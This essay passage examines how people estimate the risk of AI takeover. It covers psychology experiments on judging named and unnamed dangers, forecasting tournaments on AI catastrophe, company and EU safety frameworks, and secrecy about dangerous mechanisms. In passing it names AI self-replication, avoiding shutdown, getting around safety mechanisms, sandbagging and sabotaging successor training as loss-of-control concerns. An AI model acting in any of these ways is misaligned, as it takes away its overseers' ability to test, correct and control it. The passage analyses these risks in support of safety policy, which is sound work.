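*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the problem with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. People who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Leaving unnamed routes out of the calculation has the same effect as giving them a probability of zero.

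One can instead use a range, such as a zero to 50 percent chance that the unnamed routes work. The total in the independent-routes example is then between 61 and 80 percent, and it falls to between 44 and 72 percent after the chemist refutes nanotechnology. The refutation lowers the estimate by between 8 and 17 points for any chance within that range, so people can roughly agree on how much the chemist's work matters without agreeing on the total.

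Some decisions don't require an estimate of the risk from unnamed routes. Salmon points out that scientists can compare two known theories because the term for unknown theories appears in both calculations and cancels out. Similarly, a government deciding whether to spend more on protecting laboratories or computer networks can compare those two dangers without estimating the dangers it might have missed.

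The probability given to unnamed routes matters most when the named routes have failed. Suppose someone gives the unnamed routes a 50 percent chance and names three independent routes, and a chemist, a biologist and an engineer then refute all three. She would still estimate a 50 percent chance that the AI wins, but none of that estimate would come from a mechanism anyone had examined. She would have to defend it with evidence that more capable agents usually find a way to win, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether the three failures had made her less sure of that.

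## How people judge named and unnamed dangers

Any estimate for the unnamed routes has to rely on judgement. Psychologists have found that people can judge the same danger differently depending on how it is described. A detailed story can make an event seem more likely, and people tend to underestimate causes that aren't listed.

### An invasion of Poland

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would then suspend relations. Both events together can't be more likely than a suspension, whatever its cause. Yet the average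 estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for both events.

The invasion gives the forecaster a reason for the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is, given its cause, than how likely the two are together. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an invasion and a 30 percent chance that an invasion would lead to a suspension of diplomatic relations. The chance of both is 0.3 percent, but someone focused on the 30 percent may overestimate it.

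How the details are linked affects people's judgments more than how many there are. In another experiment, 58 percent of students wrongly thought a man chosen at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. Only 29 percent made the equivalent mistake when the question was about two men, one who had had a heart attack and another who was over 55. An AI takeover story in which each step causes the next should therefore be especially persuasive.

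The forecasters who read only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland. If so, the longer question reminded the other group of a real danger, and the 0.14 percent estimate may have been too low. The experiment shows that the two estimates are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

Another objection comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities (Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). For example, people may do better if they estimate how many men out of 100 have had heart attacks. This method is harder to apply to superintelligence, which will arrive once or not at all, though a forecaster could try to imagine 1,000 possible futures and count the bad ones.

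Yudkowsky has used the Polish example himself. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. The same warning applies to the takeover story in his book with Soares. The book presents the story as one path among many, but readers may come away thinking that this particular path is likely.

Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that something is feasible or set bounds on a probability, which is roughly how a minimum example works. But they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating a probability. Scenarios make an outcome that results from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. "The AI finds some way to win" is an outcome of the second kind, so people who judge risks by picturing them may underrate it.

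### Unpacking an event

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Dying of natural causes is the same event as dying of heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause, but people give the longer description a higher probability. Listing an event's components is called unpacking. Unpacking the alternative to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

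People might take the longer description as a hint that the researchers consider the event likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of their own telephone number. A telephone number can't be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

If support theory is right, people will think an AI is more likely to win when they read that it could do so "with nanotechnology, a pathogen, robot weapons or some other means" than when they read only that it could win. They will think it is less likely to win if they read that humans could stop it by disconnecting its computers, noticing its purchases, getting help from other AI systems or some other means. Either list could change their estimate even if they already knew everything on it. A fairer question would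 list both the ways an AI could win and the ways humans could stop it.

The theory isn't accurate enough to determine how much anyone should correct an estimate. It implies that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the total can be higher or lower.

### The car that won't start

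A fault tree is a chart of the ways something can go wrong. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what such a chart leaves out (*Fault trees*, 1978; described again in *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980). They asked students to imagine 100 occasions when a car failed to start and to divide them among the causes on a chart. Some students saw the full chart, which had six named causes, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a category for all other problems. Others saw a chart with three of the named causes missing.

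Students who saw the full chart put 7.8 percent of the failures under "all other problems" and 39 percent under the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw a chart without those three causes should have put the combined 46.8 percent under "all other problems", but they put only 14 percent there.

| Who judged | Causes missing from the chart | Share "all other problems" should have had | Share it got |
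|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the first row, students moved only about a sixth of the missing probability to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the causes they could still see. The battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent, although the students had learned nothing new about batteries.

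The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. That description seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing probability. But they should have moved all of it, and only 16 of them saw the short chart.

In a second study, people who saw a short chart also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. This result is more relevant to AI risk, because people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is as well as what would cause it.

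Adding detail to the chart had only small effects, but splitting one cause into two made that cause seem more important. A list with separate entries for diamond-like machines and protein machines might therefore make nanotechnology seem more dangerous than a list with one entry for both.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect the category "all other problems". People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which category a cause belongs in, or be influenced by how believable the researchers' cover story is. They found that failing to think of missing causes was a broad threat to accurate estimates and that ambiguous categories made matters worse.

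Slovic and colleagues quote a study of a similar effect outside the laboratory, in which people living on flood plains struggled to imagine floods worse than any they had experienced. But talking about a remote danger can make it seem more likely than the evidence warrants. Leading scientists raised hypothetical risks from recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and soon regretted it because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity.

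### Reading a story and reading an argument

Together, these experiments suggest that someone who reads a vivid story about an AI-made pathogen will overestimate the risk from pathogens and underestimate the dangers the story leaves out. She may then be too reassured if a biologist refutes the story.

Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 40 percent chance of winning, with 30 points from a pathogen and 10 from everything else. If she had seen a fuller list of routes, she would have given 15 points to a pathogen and 25 to everything else. If the pathogen route is then refuted and she just subtracts its 30 points, her estimate falls to 10 percent, when it should fall only to 25. These figures are invented, and they treat the routes as alternatives that don't overlap.

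A bare argument from capability includes no list of possible dangers, and "it would find a way" is even vaguer than "all other problems". The fault-tree results suggest that a reader will put the risk lower than she would after thinking through the possible routes to harm. However, such arguments often come with vivid comparisons, such as a cavalry regiment facing tanks, which could raise her estimate instead.

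None of these experiments was about AI, and most participants answered quickly. The experiments also can't show how large the danger is. The students' judgements about the full chart aren't a record of why cars fail, so the experimenters could show only that people contradicted each other. People can cite vivid stories to argue that AI risk is overrated or missing entries to argue that it is underrated, and both arguments may be right about different readers.

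### What forecasters said in 2022

Professional forecasters might avoid some of these mistakes if they had months to think. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which 169 people estimated risks to humanity. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on earlier questions. The institute rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

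| Event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups also disagreed about other dangers, such as nuclear weapons, but less than they did about AI. They often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the near future, so different short-term expectations didn't explain the gap.

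### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call 11 of them "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) and the other 11 "concerned" (mostly AI safety researchers and similar specialists). The participants debated online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

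Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The concerned participants' median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, but half of those who lowered their estimates cited policy responses to AI rather than anything the sceptics had said.

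Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics had also read Karnofsky's essays on AI before they started, and they still barely changed their estimates. So at least some careful readers can think about a danger for a long time without becoming alarmed. But the institute had chosen the sceptics partly for their low estimates, so other readers may be easier to persuade.

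The participants then looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. They and the researchers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of sceptic and concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5 percent.

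Arithmetic partly explains this. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance that new evidence will raise it above 1 percent. The researchers also didn't ask about the effect of several surprising answers together, which might change people's minds much more than a single one would.

### Where the means of harm came in

The questions that mattered most to the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group's tended to be about whether researchers can give AI systems the right aims. Evidence about a particular weapon might therefore change a sceptic's estimate a good deal but barely change a concerned person's.

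Among the sceptics' main arguments were that killing everyone is hard and that people shouldn't rely heavily on theoretical arguments without real examples. When concerned participants summarised the sceptics' case, one mentioned the "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying", and another said that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability. A sceptic can hold both views, since a story can show that something is possible without showing that it is likely. But if people who argue for AI risk add a story because sceptics find their case too vague, sceptics may then find it too speculative.

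The study also asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The median sceptic said 1 percent, and the median concerned participant said 32 percent. The sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe was about one-eighth of their figure, and the concerned group's was about five-eighths of theirs. This is only a rough comparison of medians, but it suggests that the sceptics think survivors would be far more likely to recover.

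Even so, the groups' estimates for mass deaths differed by a factor of 32. Proof that an AI could reach every remote island would remove one of the sceptics' reasons for doubt, but they would still doubt that AI would kill billions of people.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 percent. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Much of the groups' disagreement was about how soon things would go wrong.

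### Forecasts of progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

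In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

Some forecasts were accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment and economic growth yet. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The biggest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where forecasters expected 62 percent and models scored 82. Hacking is a possible means of harm, so this error is more relevant to AI risk than an error about mathematics would be.

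Todd's comparison covers progress, not catastrophe, so it doesn't show that the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is too low. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic already gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Faster progress does weaken the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to be dangerous enough to cause extinction. It also weakens their forecast of when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future, for which their median date was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. But it gives little evidence about whether an AI could kill people in remote places, or would want to.

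The underestimates are also less independent than they look, because a speedup in AI progress can make forecasts of test scores, revenue and mathematical discoveries all turn out too low.

### Are the probabilities worth using?

Some of the forecasters doubted their own figures. One sceptic called long-term forecasts like these "very unreliable", and a concerned participant described her estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than over two years. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. At the end of the 2023 study, individual estimates still ranged from one in a million to 55 percent.

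This is a strong objection to treating any of the medians as a measurement, and a reason not to average them. The average of 0.12 percent and 20 percent would mostly reflect how many people of each kind the institute invited.

An unreliable probability can still be useful. By giving figures, the participants discovered that they disagreed about mass deaths as well as about the last survivors, which they might not have learned by arguing in words. Some decisions also don't depend on the exact figure. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity in the same way as to a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high.

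That reply works best for precautions whose burden is small compared with the harm they might prevent, such as better security at laboratories. It works much less well for a proposal to halt AI development for decades, because a halt would also delay whatever good AI might do. For that decision, it matters a great deal whether the risk is closer to 0.12 percent or 20 percent.

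## What safeguards, secrecy and persuasion require of an argument

How much an argument for AI risk has to say about the mechanism of harm depends on what people want to do with the argument. Similarly, a smoke alarm can work without anyone knowing what is burning, but people who want to put the fire out need to know, because throwing water on burning oil spreads the flames.

### Rules for named dangers

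AI companies have built many of their safety rules around specific dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves AI. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level in biology or chemistry needs extra security, and OpenAI must add safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

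Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out similar measures for the company's two chemical and biological weapons thresholds. For models that reach the lower threshold, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

Naming a specific danger lets people test whether a model has reached a threshold. Researchers can compare how beginners do in a laboratory with and without the model, and the results can show that a company was wrong about what its model can do. Engineers also know what to build when the danger is specific. They can filter questions about dangerous pathogens, but nobody could make a filter for every question that might help someone defeat humanity.

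These rules can miss dangers that nobody has listed or knows how to test. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI put some abilities into separate "research categories" because they were poorly understood or hard to test. They include an AI copying itself without human help, getting around safety mechanisms, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). All could matter for loss of control, and the lack of a good test is no evidence that they are less dangerous. Such gaps can also spread into law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that company frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

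A threshold is also of little use if nobody has decided what happens when a model reaches it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework didn't yet specify how the company would respond to a model at the "Critical" level. The following year, OpenAI couldn't rule out that one of its models had reached that level in hacking.

### Rules based on capability

Some of Anthropic's thresholds don't name a physical means of harm. One covers AI systems capable of sabotage that would make a later, unspecified global catastrophe much more likely, for example by manipulating how a company trains its next model. Anthropic recommends measures such as restricting what AI systems can access, reviewing their code and monitoring how people use them. Such limits on autonomy could help against many mechanisms, since an AI would have trouble starting on any of them without doing something its developers hadn't approved.

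Another threshold covers AI that can automate research. Anthropic includes it because faster AI research could make all the other threats on its list "(and more)" develop very quickly. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company will also treat the threshold as reached if AI progress doubles in speed, AI is plausibly a large part of the cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

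Doubling the speed of progress means more than it seems to. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which together is worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two years of progress in one would then be worth

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

times as much, rather than 18. Even with a definition this exact, it is hard to tell whether AI caused the speedup. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold is also supposed to cover research on energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Leaving out the weapon makes a rule broader, but it doesn't remove the problem of deciding what to measure.

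The European Union combines both kinds of rule. Under its AI Act, a model counts as posing a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale risk to society, if developers used more than $10^{25}$ operations to train it. This rule is easy to apply but crude. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of part of the EU's code of practice. In a statement published with it, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote this part for about 5 to 15 companies and warn that hundreds of models may pass the limit within a few years.

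The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies that sign it agree to assess four dangers listed in an appendix to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The entry on loss of control covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it names no weapon.

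Companies also agree to look for systemic risks that aren't on the list and to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. They must then write scenarios for each risk they identify. For the four listed dangers, they must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A company can therefore accept that loss of control is a danger before knowing how it would happen, but it has to describe some possible routes to decide what to measure. This is a sensible compromise, as long as companies don't treat their scenarios as a complete list.

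### What each kind of rule protects against

The earlier example with independent routes shows why people might prefer a general limit. In that example, a hostile AI had a 65 percent chance of winning, and the overall risk was about 26 percent. A perfect defence against pathogens would lower the overall risk to about 20 percent. A limit on training could lower it by the same amount by reducing the chance that anyone builds such an AI from 80 to 61 percent, whatever weapon the AI would have used.

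If the unnamed routes have a 50 percent chance of working instead of 10, the overall risk is 32 percent, and a perfect defence against pathogens lowers it only to 29. Someone worried mainly about unnamed routes therefore has a strong reason to prefer limits on training. But those limits would also delay the benefits of AI, whereas better defences against pathogens would help against terrorists and natural epidemics too.

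A general limit still needs some account of how the danger arises. Collier argues that slightly different stories of AI takeover support quite different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful 2024 chips without international monitoring, although the largest training runs use tens of thousands. Collier traces this proposal to their belief that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that other AI systems can't monitor or counter. She says they also think that an AI able to improve its own code will hardly depend on how much computing power it has.

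Someone who instead expects several AI systems to gain power over a period of years has more reason to study today's systems and pay for monitoring. None of these beliefs is about the weapon an AI would use. People can therefore argue for a limit on chips without naming a mechanism of harm, but they have to say how quickly AI will improve and what could hold it back.

### Recipes for ruin

People sometimes have a good reason not to describe a mechanism, even when asked. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls an AI investor complaining that "doomers" never explain in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen understands the frustration but thinks the vagueness is "something to celebrate and preserve". The most direct way to convince the investor would be to describe a workable route to extinction, which would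 also help anyone who wanted to follow it. Even filling in a few of the missing steps could be dangerous.

Nielsen is especially worried about "recipes for ruin". In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he defines these as simple, easily followed ways to cause immense destruction that governments could hardly control. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could destroy the world. This separates whether such a recipe exists from whether an AI could find it, so a sceptic who doubts that AI will have godlike abilities can still consider the first question.

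He also describes an imaginary planet whose inhabitants have never seen fire. The air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary flames, but the sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. With a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, someone could start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this absurd until they understood the chemistry, after which they could do it easily.

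Nielsen argues that Earth could have a weakness like this even though nothing has set it off by chance, because chance has tried only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange matter, whereas someone who understands matter can look in the right places. This is a good argument, but it shows only that an undiscovered recipe could exist. He regards it as an open question whether one does.

Even saying that a recipe exists can be risky. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, but refused to describe it. Nielsen reports that a physicist who read the interview then worked out the design. The physicist may have decided the problem was worth attempting because Taylor had said it had a simple answer. But the design alone wasn't enough to make a bomb, because governments control the material it requires.

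Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for withholding a mechanism that is far beyond anyone's present abilities. Yudkowsky can discuss molecular nanotechnology openly because nobody knows how to build the machines. Nielsen points out a different problem with such cases, that finding a route people can describe in full doesn't require superhuman intelligence. But people may be able to describe a plan they can't carry out. Karnofsky's 300 million cooperating AI workers are easy to describe, but no human group could do what they do.

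### Checking what nobody can publish

If someone says "I know how an AI could do it, but I can't tell you," readers can't easily distinguish a dangerous secret from a bluff. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a speaker knows a workable mechanism. Speakers who know one would refuse to describe it 90 percent of the time, and speakers who don't would claim to have a secret 60 percent of the time. After hearing the refusal, a listener should put the probability that the speaker knows a workable mechanism at

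$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.27.$$

The refusal is only weak evidence. Now suppose that independent experts examine the mechanism in private. They approve 80 percent of workable mechanisms and mistakenly approve 10 percent of the others. If they approve this one, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.8}{0.27 \times 0.8 + 0.73 \times 0.1} \approx 0.75.$$

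These figures are invented, but they show how much a confidential review could add if readers trust the reviewers.

Parts of such a system already exist. Companies that sign the EU code give the EU's AI Office unredacted copies of their safety frameworks. When they publish summaries, they can remove details whose publication would weaken their safeguards. Anthropic's public risk reports may also omit details that people could use to cause harm, but the company promises to disclose each omission.

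Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review, which the company calls an experiment. Reviewers would see nearly everything and publish their judgement of the report's reasoning, including whether they agree with the removals and whether any of the missing material matters to their disagreements with the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has to approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy requires a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to assess the risk.

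These reviews cover a company's models, so they wouldn't automatically extend to a private citizen's theory of how a superintelligence could kill everyone. If such a theory were reviewed, every additional reader could leak the mechanism, and reviewers might have to work out missing steps to judge whether it was feasible. If they rejected the theory, they might be unable to publish their reasons, so other experts couldn't check those either.

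Confidential review is therefore most useful for the few details that are dangerous. People can discuss much of the rest in public. The RAND team published its doubts about whether a pathogen could reach isolated communities, but didn't explain how to make one. Someone who keeps a recipe secret can still say whether the AI would need human helpers, how long the plan would take and what evidence would show that the plan wouldn't work.

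### Nanotechnology as the lead example

In 2013, a doctoral student in materials science started the LessWrong discussion *For FAI* to ask whether molecular nanotechnology was the best example for people worried about AI to use. The student already believed that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth, but was nervous about sharing writing on the subject with colleagues. The student would have dismissed the whole movement as "soft science fiction" if the step from smart computers to nanobots had been the first thing they encountered.

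Yudkowsky replied that Drexler's *Nanosystems* had already dealt with the physics in detail. The student answered that this might settle the matter for Yudkowsky but not for his audience, who would now have to accept two controversial claims instead of one. Yudkowsky objected that the student had changed the subject, first calling nanotechnology unsupported and then, when given support, complaining about publicity. The student said publicity had been the point from the start.

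Both had a reasonable complaint, since a sound example can still put readers off, and their discomfort isn't an argument against the physics. But *Nanosystems* didn't support everything Yudkowsky's argument needed. A commenter who had tried to make a career in nanotechnology thought that Drexler got the physics right, but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the technology went well beyond Drexler's.

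The student preferred more familiar methods, such as manipulating people and rigging elections. These are easier to believe in because people have used them many times. But no one who used them has ever controlled the whole world, so a claim about permanent control would need further evidence. Self-replicating machines that worked as Yudkowsky imagines would support a much stronger conclusion, but fewer readers believe they are possible. The more persuasive example may therefore support a weaker conclusion. Another commenter suspected that manipulation seems like the obvious route only because humans specialize in it.

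Critics can mistake a weak example for the whole case. "Diamondoid bacteria" is easy to attack because the phrase sounds strange, but refuting that example does not affect Karnofsky's argument or the one about gradual disempowerment.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they deliberately kept nanotechnology out of the takeover story in their book, but Collier's review quotes a line from the book about "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond". She uses the phrase as a joke rather than an argument, calling it a Yudkowsky classic and ending the review by saying that his beliefs have the strength of diamond too. Her main objections are about how quickly AI will improve, so they would apply even if the machines were feasible.

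It is hard to know which kind of example would persuade more people. The student was only one reader and was guessing how a different introduction would have felt. Karnofsky's essays, which rely on more ordinary means, didn't convince the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, but the study didn't compare the essays with arguments based on nanotechnology.

Researchers could make the comparison directly by randomly giving readers an argument with nanotechnology, one with hacking and manipulation, or one with no mechanism, then asking how likely they think a catastrophe is. A week later, they could show the first two groups an expert's refutation of the example and ask again. If the nanotechnology group ended up less worried than the readers who never saw a mechanism, the example would have reduced support for the argument overall.
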